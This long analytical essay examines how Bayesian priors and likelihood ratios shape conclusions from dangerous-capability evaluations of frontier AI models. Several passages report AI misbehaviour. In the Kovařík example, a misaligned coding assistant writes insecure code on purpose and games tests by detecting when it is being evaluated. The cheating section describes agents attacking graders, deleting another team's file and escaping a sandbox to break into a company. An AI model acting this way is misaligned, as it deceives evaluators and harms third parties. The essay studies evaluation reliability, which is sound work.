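In percentage points, the error from assuming a 50/50 prior depends on the strength of the test. If the right prior is 2%, the assumption overstates the probability of danger by about 74 points when the likelihood ratio is 9 and by 32 points when it is 100. With the DNA evidence, the difference is too small to notice. A useless test, with a ratio of 1, leaves the two estimates at 50% and 2%, a gap of 48 points. The gap therefore widens and then narrows as tests improve, and it is widest when the likelihood ratio is the square root of (1 − π)/π, where π is the right prior. For a prior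 of 2%, that ratio is 7, so a test about as good as the imaginary one is close to the worst case for assuming 50/50. Brenner's view that the convention is generally harmless in practice concerned paternity indexes in the thousands and above, and it would be a mistake to apply it to weaker evidence.

### Working backwards from the answer

An evaluator who can't defend any particular prior can run the calculation the other way and ask what prior a conclusion requires. For a flag to make danger at least as likely as not, the prior odds multiplied by LR must come to at least 1. The prior odds must therefore be at least 1/LR, which as a probability is:

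**π ≥ 1 / (1 + LR)**

With the imaginary test, anyone who thought the model less than 10% likely to be dangerous beforehand should still think it is probably not dangerous after a flag. That threshold falls to about 1% with a likelihood ratio of 100, and to about 1 in 287 million with the DNA evidence.

The same method works for any level of confidence. To be 95% sure after a flag from the imaginary test, an evaluator must have been 68% sure beforehand. Colquhoun makes this calculation for scientific experiments that just reach the usual standard of statistical significance. Such a result has a likelihood ratio of about 3, so a researcher who wants no more than a 5% risk of a false positive must have been 87% sure of the effect before running the experiment.

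The statistician I. J. Good proposed working backwards from a conclusion to the prior it requires more than seventy years ago, as Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021) recount in *Reverse‐Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*. His example was extrasensory perception, where believers and sceptics were never going to agree on a prior. Suppose someone guesses a series of random digits from 0 to 9 and gets every one right. A real psychic would always succeed, while a guesser has a one in ten chance with each digit, so *n* correct guesses have a likelihood ratio of 10 to the power *n*. After three correct guesses, anyone whose prior odds were below 1 to 1,000 should still think the psychic explanation less likely than not. After twenty, that would require prior odds below 1 to a hundred billion billion.

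Held and colleagues report that some statisticians consider the reversal a kind of cheating, since it lets people choose the prior that gives the answer they want. The complaint would be fair if someone worked out the required prior and then adopted it. But people can do the calculation without believing that the model had a 10% chance of being dangerous. They learn from it that they need a reason to believe this before they can conclude from the flag that the model is probably dangerous.

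### When 50% is too low

So far the 50/50 prior has overstated the chance that a flagged model is dangerous. It understates that chance if the right prior is above 50%. Suppose 90% of the models in the group are above the threshold, perhaps because each is a stronger successor to a model that had nearly reached it. Out of 1,000 models, the imaginary test flags 810 of the 900 dangerous ones and 10 of the other 100. A flagged model therefore has a 98.8% chance of being dangerous, while the 50/50 prior gives 90%.

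That difference probably wouldn't change what anyone did. The prior matters more for the models that the test clears. The test misses 90 of the 900 dangerous models and correctly passes 90 of the 100 safe ones, so half of the 180 models with a clean result are dangerous. Someone with a 50/50 prior would put the chance that a cleared model is dangerous at 10%. A developer who released the model based on that figure would be taking five times the risk they thought they were.

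At a base rate of 2%, a 50/50 prior is wrong about clean results in the opposite direction, overstating the risk. Only two of the 884 models that pass are dangerous, or about 0.2%, but the 50/50 prior again gives 10%. That figure is the same at every base rate because the prior doesn't depend on which models the evaluator is testing.

A 50/50 prior isn't a cautious compromise in a dangerous-capability evaluation. Colquhoun argues that 50% is the largest prior a scientist may legitimately assume without good data. That limit is sensible for someone who wants to announce a discovery, because a low prior guards against claiming too much. But when a model is being tested for a dangerous capability, the claim that most needs guarding against may be that the model is safe, and capping the prior probability of the capability at 50% would make that claim easier to make.

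The prior also affects how much testing is enough. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a regulator who must distinguish a model that gives harmful answers to 1% of test prompts from one that does so for 0.5%. (These are rates of harmful behaviour rather than levels of ability, but the arithmetic is the same.) The regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one. Starting from even odds, the regulator needs 915 independent prompts with no harmful answers.

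By Kaur's formula, the regulator would need 142 clean prompts with a prior of 2% and 1,351 with a prior of 90%. With a prior of 0.1%, the rule would allow release with no test at all. So 915 clean prompts is a standard of safety only for someone who accepts the even prior odds. In the template for reporting such results, Kaur therefore asks evaluators to state their prior odds.

### Four risks at 50% each

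People who use the 50/50 prior for more than one question can also contradict themselves, regardless of whether that prior is too high or too low.

Evaluators usually look for more than one danger. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, as CSET summarises it, requires them always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capability; and harmful manipulation. Suppose an evaluator gives a new model a 50% chance of being above the danger threshold for each risk, and treats the four as independent. The chance that the model is below all four thresholds is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. Before running any tests, the evaluator is therefore committed to a 94% chance that the model is dangerous in at least one way.

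Dividing the risks more finely further raises the chance of at least one danger. If the evaluator counts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats separately, there are seven risks, and the chance rises to 99.2%.

The 94% figure assumes that the four risks are independent. A model that is very good at one of these things is probably good at others, which lowers the figure. But for a person who gives each risk 50%, the chance that the model is dangerous in at least one of these ways is still higher than 50%, unless the four abilities always come together, so that any model above one threshold is above them all.

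An evaluator could instead apply the 50/50 prior to that general question. If the four risks are independent and equally likely, each gets a prior of about 16%, and a flag from a biology test with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises the probability of the biological risk to 63% rather than 90%. The evaluator can't use the principle of indifference to decide which question to start with.

The Los Angeles paternity example had the same weakness. John Maynard Keynes, the economist who named the principle, described this weakness in *A Treatise on Probability* (Keynes, 1921). He considers a man who might come from Great Britain, Ireland or France, assuming nobody knows how large these countries are. The principle makes the three countries equally likely, so the man is twice as likely to come from the British Isles as from France. But if the possibilities are listed as "the British Isles" and "France",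 the principle makes those two equally likely.

Another of Keynes's examples, about volume and density, has a close equivalent in capability thresholds. Suppose an evaluator knows only that a model makes people between one and five times as fast at a dangerous task, and that the threshold is three times as fast. If every speed in that range is equally likely, the model has a 50% chance of being above the threshold. But the same range can be expressed as the time people need, which is between a fifth of the usual time and all of it, with the threshold at a third. If every time in that range is equally likely, the chance of being above the threshold is only about 17%. The evaluator has the same information in both cases and has only changed the unit.

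Keynes still thought the principle could apply when the relevant evidence is symmetrical, so that whatever one knows about one possibility has a counterpart for the other. That plausibly describes an unopened deck of cards, but evaluators usually know something about a model, such as how its predecessor performed, that favors one possibility over the other.

### Starting again with every test

The other contradiction appears when several tests bear on the same danger. The results of independent tests combine by multiplication, as *An Information Gap in DNA Evidence Interpretation* notes for forensic evidence. The posterior odds after one test become the prior odds for the next. Tests of the same model are often not independent, and multiplying their results then overstates the combined evidence.

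If the correct prior is 2%, one flag from the imaginary test, given its likelihood ratio, raises the probability that the model has the dangerous capability to 15.5%. A second independent flag raises it to 62%, and a third to 94%. An evaluator who resets the prior to 50/50 before each test reports 90% after every flag, so the second and third flags don't change the estimate.

If an evaluator goes back to 50/50 before each test, only the last result counts, even though the order of the results shouldn't matter. Suppose a model passes three tests and the fourth flags it. An evaluator who started at 50/50 and updated on every result would put the probability of danger at about 1%, since the flag cancels one of the clean results and leaves two. An evaluator who went back to 50/50 each time would put it at 90%. If the flag had come first, that evaluator would put it at 10%.

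This mistake is easy to make without noticing, because it can happen without any one person being careless. Four teams can each test the model for the same ability and convert their own result into a percentage, starting from even odds. Anyone who reads only the latest report then discards the other three results, even though no team discarded anything.

### A safety case that starts at 50%

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a hypothetical company that has built an AI coding assistant and assigns a prior probability of 50% to the assistant being misaligned, meaning that it has aims its developers did not want. A misaligned assistant would sometimes write insecure code on purpose. The company runs 1,000 tests and plans to release the assistant for 10,000 uses if it passes every one.

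In the simplest version of the argument, a misaligned assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time, at random, and an aligned one never does. The chance that a misaligned assistant passes all 1,000 tests is then 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Since the prior odds were even, these are also the odds that an assistant that passes every test is misaligned. Kovařík and colleagues give them as less than 1 in 20,000.

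The example differs from a flag on a capability test because it concerns what the assistant is inclined to do rather than what it can do, and because the result is negative. The authors also present their models as basic illustrations, not as descriptions of how any company reasons.

Changing the prior makes little difference here. With a prior of 2%, the odds of misalignment after 1,000 clean tests are about 1 in 1.1 million, and with a prior of 90% they are about 1 in 2,600. As with the DNA evidence in *Thomas*, the assumed evidence is strong enough to outweigh most priors.

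Kovařík and colleagues criticize the assumption behind that strength, that a misaligned assistant misbehaves at a fixed rate whatever the consequences. In another of their models, the assistant can't tell tests from real use and chooses the rate that lets it insert as many flaws as possible without losing its chance of release. Its best choice is to misbehave about once in every 1,000 tasks, which gives it a 37% chance of passing every test.

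The authors do not recalculate the odds, but this is easy to do. A clean record now has a likelihood ratio of only about 0.37. After 1,000 passed tests, the probability of misalignment is 27% if the prior was 50%, 0.7% if it was 2%, and 77% if it was 90%. The result now depends mostly on the prior, which barely mattered when the tests were decisive.

In the most pessimistic model, the assistant always knows when it is being tested. A misaligned assistant then behaves perfectly until release, so it is as likely to pass as an aligned one, and the likelihood ratio is 1. A company that was 50% confident that its assistant was aligned would still be 50% confident after the assistant passed a thousand tests.

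## How common are dangerous models?

People who warn about base rates usually have something rare in mind. Dethier's *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* uses a typical example: a disease that affects one person in a thousand, and a test that is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the person has it. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, the chance that they are ill is only about 2%. This example doesn't show that most flags on AI models are false alarms, because how common dangerous models are depends on which models one counts and which threshold one applies. For one important threshold, they don't seem to be rare, at least among the models tested most thoroughly.

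### Which models to count

The widest group is every model ever released. Public repositories hold well over a million models, most of which are small, specialised, or lightly altered copies of others. If 1,000 models out of two million were above Anthropic's lower chemical and biological threshold (both figures are illustrative), the base rate would be 0.05%. A model flagged by the imaginary test would then have less than a 0.5% chance of being dangerous.

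Evaluators, however, spend expert time on models that might be dangerous, not on models picked at random from a repository. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials and other laborious checks for a model that does not push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change the assessment. A model that gets the full set of tests is therefore unusual, and the rate of dangerous models among all models is nearly useless as a prior for it.

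Anthropic's recent top models are a much narrower group. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold, CB-1, but not the higher one, CB-2. It classified Opus 5 the same way in July, Mythos 5.1 at the start of September, and Opus 5.5 three weeks later. In November, it judged Mythos 5.2 to be below CB-2 as well.

By this record, four out of four top models are dangerous if the threshold is CB-1, and none out of five are if it is CB-2, for the same developer over the same period.

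Neither figure can serve as a prior as it stands. No clean result could ever lower a prior of 100%, and no flag could raise a prior of zero, which is the difficulty the Connecticut judges ran into with the presumption of innocence. A traditional repair is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts the probability that it will happen next time at:

**(s + 1) / (n + 2)**

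This gives 83% for the lower threshold and 14% for the higher one. The rule starts by assuming that every base rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so with no trials it gives one half, the same as the 50/50 prior. With only a handful of models, that starting assumption still has a large influence on the result. A different conventional assumption, due to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, replaces the formula with (s + 0.5) / (n + 1) and gives 90% and 8%.

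Estimating a base rate requires deciding which models to count. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 should probably count once, because they are one underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Unreleased models are harder to deal with. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August risk assessment, Mowshowitz (2026) describes an internal "Model 2" that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic does not plan to release. Mowshowitz sees possible innocent reasons, such as specialisation for internal work, but also suggests that the model may be too dangerous to release. If developers hold back models partly because they are dangerous, the base rate among released models will be too low for the models that most need testing.

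### How the wording changes the count

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) changed its higher threshold in May. In February, a model reached the threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to obtain and use weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The threshold is now harder to reach in that the model must be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, but easier in that the potential harm need only be catastrophic.

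The verdict on Mythos 5 may have depended on this. Anthropic called it "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. Under the February wording, that comes close to saying the model was over the threshold, although the threshold also required the weapons to be far worse than a pandemic that killed millions. Mowshowitz thinks replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries about considering only that one.

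Other developers use their own thresholds, which makes an industry-wide base rate even harder to define. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A month later, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the early-warning level for its own threshold, which the company uses to notice models before they reach the threshold itself. These are probably different findings, so anyone pooling such records would have to decide whether to count them together.

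### What a developer's classification measures

The four-out-of-four figure also doesn't show how many models are dangerous, because nobody has established that any of the four can do what the lower threshold describes. Anthropic's main reason for its verdict on Mythos 5.1 was that the model is generally more capable than earlier ones, which the company had "conservatively treated" as having reached CB-1. Each classification is thus based on the previous one, and the four verdicts may rest largely on a single older judgement. Anthropic adds that it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place. That is a sensible use of a safety team's time, but it makes the verdicts poor evidence of how common dangerous models are.

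The negative verdicts on CB-2 are also decisions. In its February policy, Anthropic said it could not yet specify in much detail which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold. Its assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied heavily on weaknesses that experts had noticed. The model rarely produced original ideas, reassured users about obstacles until they challenged it, and sometimes misreported the findings of papers it cited.

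Other evidence pointed the other way. In one exercise, five teams of biologists and AI specialists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The two teams with plant pathologists scored slightly higher than the three without, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best team without pathologists beat one of the teams with them on every measure. The model therefore seems uncomfortably close to a threshold about replacing specialists. Anthropic concluded that specialists keep a modest edge and that the model is below CB-2, but it also restricted the model's help with dual-use biology research more tightly than it had for weaker models. A table of classifications would show only a "no" for this model, without the evidence that it was close to the threshold.

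Mowshowitz describes close calls of this kind as "a function of vibes", but agrees with most of the resulting decisions. In the review of the risk assessment, Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find some other way around it. The developer would probably also treat an obviously risky model as having crossed the threshold, even if it was technically below. This may well produce good decisions, but it also means that the record of classifications partly measures what developers thought they ought to do.

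Using developers' past verdicts as a base rate is partly circular, because those verdicts rest partly on the same tests. Suppose a virology test is too easy, and a developer classifies a model as dangerous mainly because of its high score. An evaluator uses that verdict as the prior for the next model, runs the same test, gets another high score and raises the probability again. The flaw in the test has now raised it twice. Developers also draw on expert reviewers and on their own use of the model, so their verdicts are still evidence about its ability. Evaluators can use these verdicts as long as they don't count the same test results again as new evidence.

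### When each release is stronger than the last

The share of past AI models that were dangerous can be a poor guide to the next one when each model is more capable than the last. The prevalence of most diseases, by contrast, changes slowly enough that last year's figure is a fair guide to this year's. Suppose a developer releases ten models, each stronger than the last, and the eighth is the first above a danger threshold. Just before the eighth release, the historical frequency is zero out of seven, so an evaluator who relied on it would be most confident that the next model is below the threshold just when that is first false. Before the eleventh release, the frequency is 30%, although the eleventh model is almost certainly above the threshold.

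It is better to start from the predecessor. Let p be the probability that the previous model was above the threshold, given everything known about it, and let h be the probability that the new model has crossed if the previous one had not. If abilities never fall from one release to the next:

**prior = p + (1 − p)h**

With p at 80% and h at 20%, which might suit the lower threshold, the prior is 84%. With both at 5%, which might suit the higher one, it is about 10%. Small chances add up over successive releases. If each release has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold, the chance that at least one of five has crossed it is 23%, and testing has to be good enough to bring that figure down. Mowshowitz made a similar point about Mythos 5.2, writing that "the frog continues to boil". The chance that this improvement had crossed the line seemed small, but Mowshowitz doubted that Anthropic's method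 would catch a sudden change in advance.

Abilities sometimes fall, or at least fail to rise. Biologists who had tried both models rated Mythos 5.1 as equal to or worse than Mythos 5. The formula's result is therefore too high, though probably only slightly when p is small.

The value of h should depend on how much the new model has improved and how far earlier models were from being dangerous. In an exercise that Mowshowitz quotes from the Mythos 5.2 system card, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier. No report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The jump in working days is a reason to raise h, but it should stay fairly low given the feasibility scores.

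Benchmark trends are of limited help. On the updated version of the virology test with images, Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55, but on the older version Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Anthropic does not regard such differences as meaningful. All these scores are far above the expert average, so the test can no longer show which of two similar models is closer to a threshold.

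Broader indexes have a different problem, which is that a model can apparently improve a lot at the one ability a capability threshold concerns while its overall score barely moves. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, on which the unreleased Model 2 leads Mythos 5 by only 1.5 points, or about a month of progress by Mowshowitz's reckoning. But on a test of how well a model could replace Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. The index is also imprecise. Mythos 5.1 scored 162, with a 95% confidence interval from 158 to 169, which is roughly seven months of progress at the same rate.

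### What forecasters expected

Forecasts can also supply a prior, but readers can easily take the wrong number from them. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% assuming an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Adding safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of DNA orders lowered it to 0.4%.

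The 1.5% is the probability of a catastrophe in a given year *if* such a model exists. The respondents assumed the capability, so the figure is not a prior for whether a model is dangerous in the sense used here.

The experts in the same study did forecast capability, but poorly. Most expected that no model would match the virologists until after 2030. The institute checked with SecureBio, which co-developed the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so in April 2025, before the study came out. A prior based on the experts' dates would have made success by a 2025 model look very unlikely.

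That is a single question, and doing well on a benchmark is much easier than building a weapon. Still, the experts were wrong by at least five years, in the direction that makes a prior too low. Evaluators who rely on forecasts of this kind have good reason to raise the upper end of their range. The harm forecasts are much harder to check, because even if the annual risk is 1.5%, there is an 86% chance that ten years will pass without such an epidemic.

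### Does the group's frequency apply to this model?

Even if someone found a reliable base rate for frontier models, it would be open to question whether that rate should determine what an evaluator believes about a particular model. Dethier examines a long dispute about this between the philosophers Deborah Mayo and Colin Howson. Howson used the disease example to argue that classical statistics, which judges a test by its error rates and does without priors for most hypotheses, commits the base-rate fallacy. Mayo replied that a classical statistician would also use the prevalence of the disease in this case, because the patient is drawn at random from a population in which the rate is known. Dethier thinks Mayo is clearly right about that.

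Mayo's own example applies the same numbers to college readiness. Only one person in a thousand in a poor town is ready for college. A student from the town passes a readiness test that is wrong 5% of the time in either direction. If the town's rate is the prior, the student is still only about 2% likely to be ready, so the test was hardly worth taking. Mayo thinks the town's rate should not determine the conclusion about this student, because nobody picked the student at random. Isaac Levi, arguing from a subjective view of probability, agreed that a person does not have to set the prior equal to the group's frequency.

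Most Bayesians would answer that the base rate is relevant even if it isn't binding, and that a poor prior gives a poor answer, just as a false premise does in logic. Dethier concludes that the example is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already sympathise with Mayo's approach.

A new frontier model is more like the student than the patient, because nobody drew it at random and its developers know its predecessor's scores, its training and how it performs in daily use. Mayo's example is troubling partly because a person's neighbourhood in America is often a proxy for race and the student suffers an injustice, which does not carry over to models. But the example also shows how a confident prior can lead an evaluator to disregard good evidence. An evaluator who is sure that small open models are harmless may dismiss a flag that deserved a second look. The group's frequency seems a reasonable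 prior when an evaluator knows nothing that sets the model apart from the group. It should count for less as specific information comes in, and there is usually a lot of that for frontier models.

Dethier also discusses a man who decides to throw away his lottery ticket if more than 10,000 have been sold. If they have, his ticket is almost certainly a loser, but he would have thrown away the winning ticket too. Similarly, someone who declared every top Claude model since June to be below CB-2, without running any tests, would have agreed with Anthropic all five times, but would also wrongly clear the first model to cross that threshold. Mayo holds that scientists mainly want to know how severely a claim has been tested, while critics such as Peter Achinstein want to know how probable it is. A decision about releasing a model seems to require both.

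### Ranges instead of a number

A sceptic can accept all this and still say that no defensible number exists. Egon Pearson, who developed classical hypothesis testing with Jerzy Neyman, recalled that they knew inferences must use prior information but gave up on priors because it was "so rarely possible to give sure numerical values" to them (quoted in Dethier). The same objection applies to the values of p and h above.

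Any conclusion about the model drawn from a flag requires a prior, even if no number is stated. An evaluator who can't defend one value can often defend a range. For a new top Claude model, a range of 60% to 95% seems fair for the lower threshold. The high scores support the upper end, while the null result from the real laboratory and Anthropic's own doubts support the lower end. For the higher threshold, 2% to 20% seems fair, since experts keep finding the same weaknesses but the verdict on Mythos 5 was close. These ranges are judgements, and other people could reasonably set different limits.

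With the imaginary test, a flagged model would then have a 93% to 99% chance of being above the lower threshold and a 16% to 69% chance of being above the higher one. The 50/50 prior gives 90% in both cases. The choice of prior hardly matters for the lower threshold, but for the higher one it determines whether a flagged model is probably dangerous.

Using a range for the prior doesn't end the argument, because someone still has to choose the endpoints. Widening the range until nobody objects doesn't help, since a range from 0% to 100% is still 0% to 100% after any flag, however strong the test. It's also not obvious how to learn who chose well. Nobody has a record for CB-2 like the one paternity laboratories have, and developers replace their models every few months, usually long before anyone could find out whether the verdict on the old one was right.

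## How often does an evaluation flag a model that is not dangerous?

A flag can be wrong in two ways. The score may overstate what the model can do, for example because the model found the answers online instead of working them out. Or the score may be accurate but the task may be a poor stand-in for the danger, as when a model answers hard questions about virology but is little help to anyone in a laboratory. Both mistakes raise the false-positive rate. An evaluator can often catch an inflated score by reading the record of what the model did, but someone has to compare the task with a more realistic one to find out whether it resembles the danger.

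### Scores that are too high

Test questions sometimes leak onto the web. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) measured how much AI models help novices with difficult biology problems, and a few participants found the exact questions from two public tests online. A model with a search tool could find them too, and a model trained on those pages wouldn't need to search.

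Lucky guesses are a fairly small problem, at least in the virology test with images that Anthropic and others use, because the model must pick out every true statement in a list and no false ones. A random guess succeeds one time in 16 when a question lists four statements, and one time in 1,024 when it lists ten.

Luck matters more when an evaluator runs a test several times and keeps the best result. Suppose the threshold is 16 successes on 20 tasks. A model that succeeds at such tasks 60% of the time has a 5% chance of reaching the threshold in a single run, and a 23% chance if the evaluator takes the best of five runs. For a model that succeeds 75% of the time, the chance rises from 41% to 93%.

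Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, credit for the best of five attempts on two long virology tasks. The model's best score on one task was 0.83. On the other it scored 0.72 on "pass@5", which gives credit if any of five attempts succeeds. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a pass@5 of 0.72 would mean that a single attempt succeeds only 22% of the time. Scoring this way makes sense because an attacker can also try five times, but five attempts are much less useful to a novice who can't tell which one is right.

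Graders also make errors, which can make a model look more or less capable than it is. Experts graded answers to 33 questions about biological weapons by hand for Anthropic, which considered the scores unreliable. Opus 4 beat human experts on 17 of the questions, while two older and generally weaker Claude models had each beaten them on 18.

### Cheating

An agent that can't solve a task may look up the solution or attack the grading software, and the evaluation then records a success. Rates of cheating vary widely between models in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one of the test's 25 scenarios, an agent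 assigned to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

These figures are not false-positive rates. Gray Swan uses ordinary tasks that don't measure dangerous capabilities, and cheating produces a false positive only if it works, nobody notices it, and it raises the score above the threshold.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured cheating in actual capability tests. In its hacking exercises, a model has to find a hidden string of characters without going outside the permitted targets. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor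 that looked for cheating may have missed some. Its staff also read transcripts by hand before publishing any capability result, and to their knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results. Asking the models would not replace these checks, because they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

At worst, cheating leaves an evaluator with no usable score. METR (2026), an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted every cheat as a failure, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheats as successes. When METR left out the runs with cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (over five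 years of full-time work).

METR usually counts cheats as failures, but this can also distort the score. If the model could have solved some of those tasks without cheating, the score is too low and a dangerous model could look safe. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. Because its own test provided so little evidence, METR based this conclusion on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together are close to a prior.

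An evaluator also cannot simply correct a score using a published cheating rate, because the rate depends heavily on the set-up. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Under instructions that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate get away with cheating, 94% cheated. METR also warns that a fall in visible misbehaviour could mean that models have learned to hide it, so even a rate as low as 0.8% is reassuring only if the monitoring reliably detects cheating.

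How a model cheats on an evaluation can be more alarming than its score. CSIS recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity evaluation used a previously unknown vulnerability to get out of their isolated test environment. They then broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat. A score obtained this way is worthless, but breaking into a real company is better evidence of hacking ability than most exercises can provide. An evaluator who only recorded the run as a failure would have missed that evidence.

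Whether a flag based on cheating is false depends on which capability the threshold covers. A model that hacks the grading computer to get the answers to a virology test has shown nothing about its knowledge of virology, but a flag for hacking ability would be correct.

### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

The number of harmless models a developer flags also depends on who has the burden of proof. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under "AI Safety Level 3", a set of protections that includes filters against help with weapons and tighter security for the model's files. The threshold for these protections was much like today's CB-1, except that it also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model needed the protections if it reached this threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below it.

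Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company had not decided whether Opus 4 was over the threshold and might remove the protections if further study showed that the model was below it. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

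The table compares the main published test results for Opus 4 with those for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released alongside it and judged to be below the threshold.

| Test | Anthropic's marks | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-planning trial (uplift) | up to 2.8× acceptable, 5× or more a significant added risk | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| First long virology task | below 50% rules danger out, above 80% rules it in | 55% | 83% |
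| Second long virology task | same marks | 63.5% | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | expert average of 22.1% | above | above |
| Weapons-knowledge questions | expert level on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

In the planning trial, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the model and some with only the internet. The uplift from Opus 4 was 2.53, below the level Anthropic had called acceptable, but Anthropic considered it too close to that level to rule out the danger.

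That was reasonable given how small the trial was. Each group had only 8 to 10 people, and the average scores were 25% ± 13% without the model and 63% ± 13% with Opus 4. At the extremes of those margins, the uplift could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3. But Sonnet 4's group scored 42% ± 11%, so its uplift could be as high as 4.4, also well over 2.8. Sonnet 4 was in the uncertain zone on both virology tasks too. These results alone don't explain why Anthropic flagged one model and cleared the other, so it must have relied on its overall judgement, including reports from outside experts that Opus 4 seemed qualitatively different from earlier models.

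Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, noticed that the upper mark, a fivefold uplift, would require a score of 125%, because the people without the model scored 25%. If 100% is the maximum, the trial could clear a model or leave its status in doubt, but it could never show that the model was dangerous.

The virology questions with images were no better at separating the models. Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and the older Sonnet 3.7 all beat the expert average, although Anthropic had judged both Sonnet models to be below the threshold. By the company's own verdicts, this test flagged both models that were not dangerous. Anthropic recognised that the test was no longer informative.

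A rule of acting unless danger can be ruled out produces more false positives by design. To see how many more, suppose that the imaginary test has three outcomes, in these proportions:

| Outcome | Dangerous models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly above the threshold | 90% | 10% |
| Unclear | 9% | 30% |
| Clearly below the threshold | 1% | 60% |

A developer who acts only when a model is clearly above the threshold still catches 90% of dangerous models and flags 10% of the others, so the likelihood ratio of a flag is 9. A more cautious developer, who acts unless the model is clearly below the threshold, catches 99% of dangerous models but flags 40% of the others, so the ratio falls to about 2.5. If the prior is 10%, a flagged model has a 22% chance of being dangerous under the cautious rule, compared with 50% under the other. But only 0.2% of the models cleared under the cautious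 rule are dangerous, compared with 1.2% under the other. Which rule is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

In this example, an unclear result is evidence against danger, because it is more common among models below the threshold than above it. A model flagged only because its result was unclear has a 3% chance of being dangerous, down from 10% before the evaluation. The developer may still be right to add safeguards, but someone who hears only that the evaluation flagged the model will probably raise their estimate of the danger when they should lower it.

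Ruling out an ability also takes more testing than one might think. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, observe that evaluators can easily show that a model can do something but rarely have rigorous evidence that it can't. They treat the problem as a statistical test of whether the model's true success rate is below some limit p₀. If a model fails all *n* independent attempts, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its success rate is below p₀ only when:

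**(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.05**

With a limit of 5%, this takes 59 failures in a row. A developer who made only 20 attempts and insisted on this standard would have to flag every model, including one that could never do the task. Even with 59 attempts, a safe model with a true success rate of 1% has a 45% chance of succeeding at least once, and the evaluator then couldn't rule the danger out.

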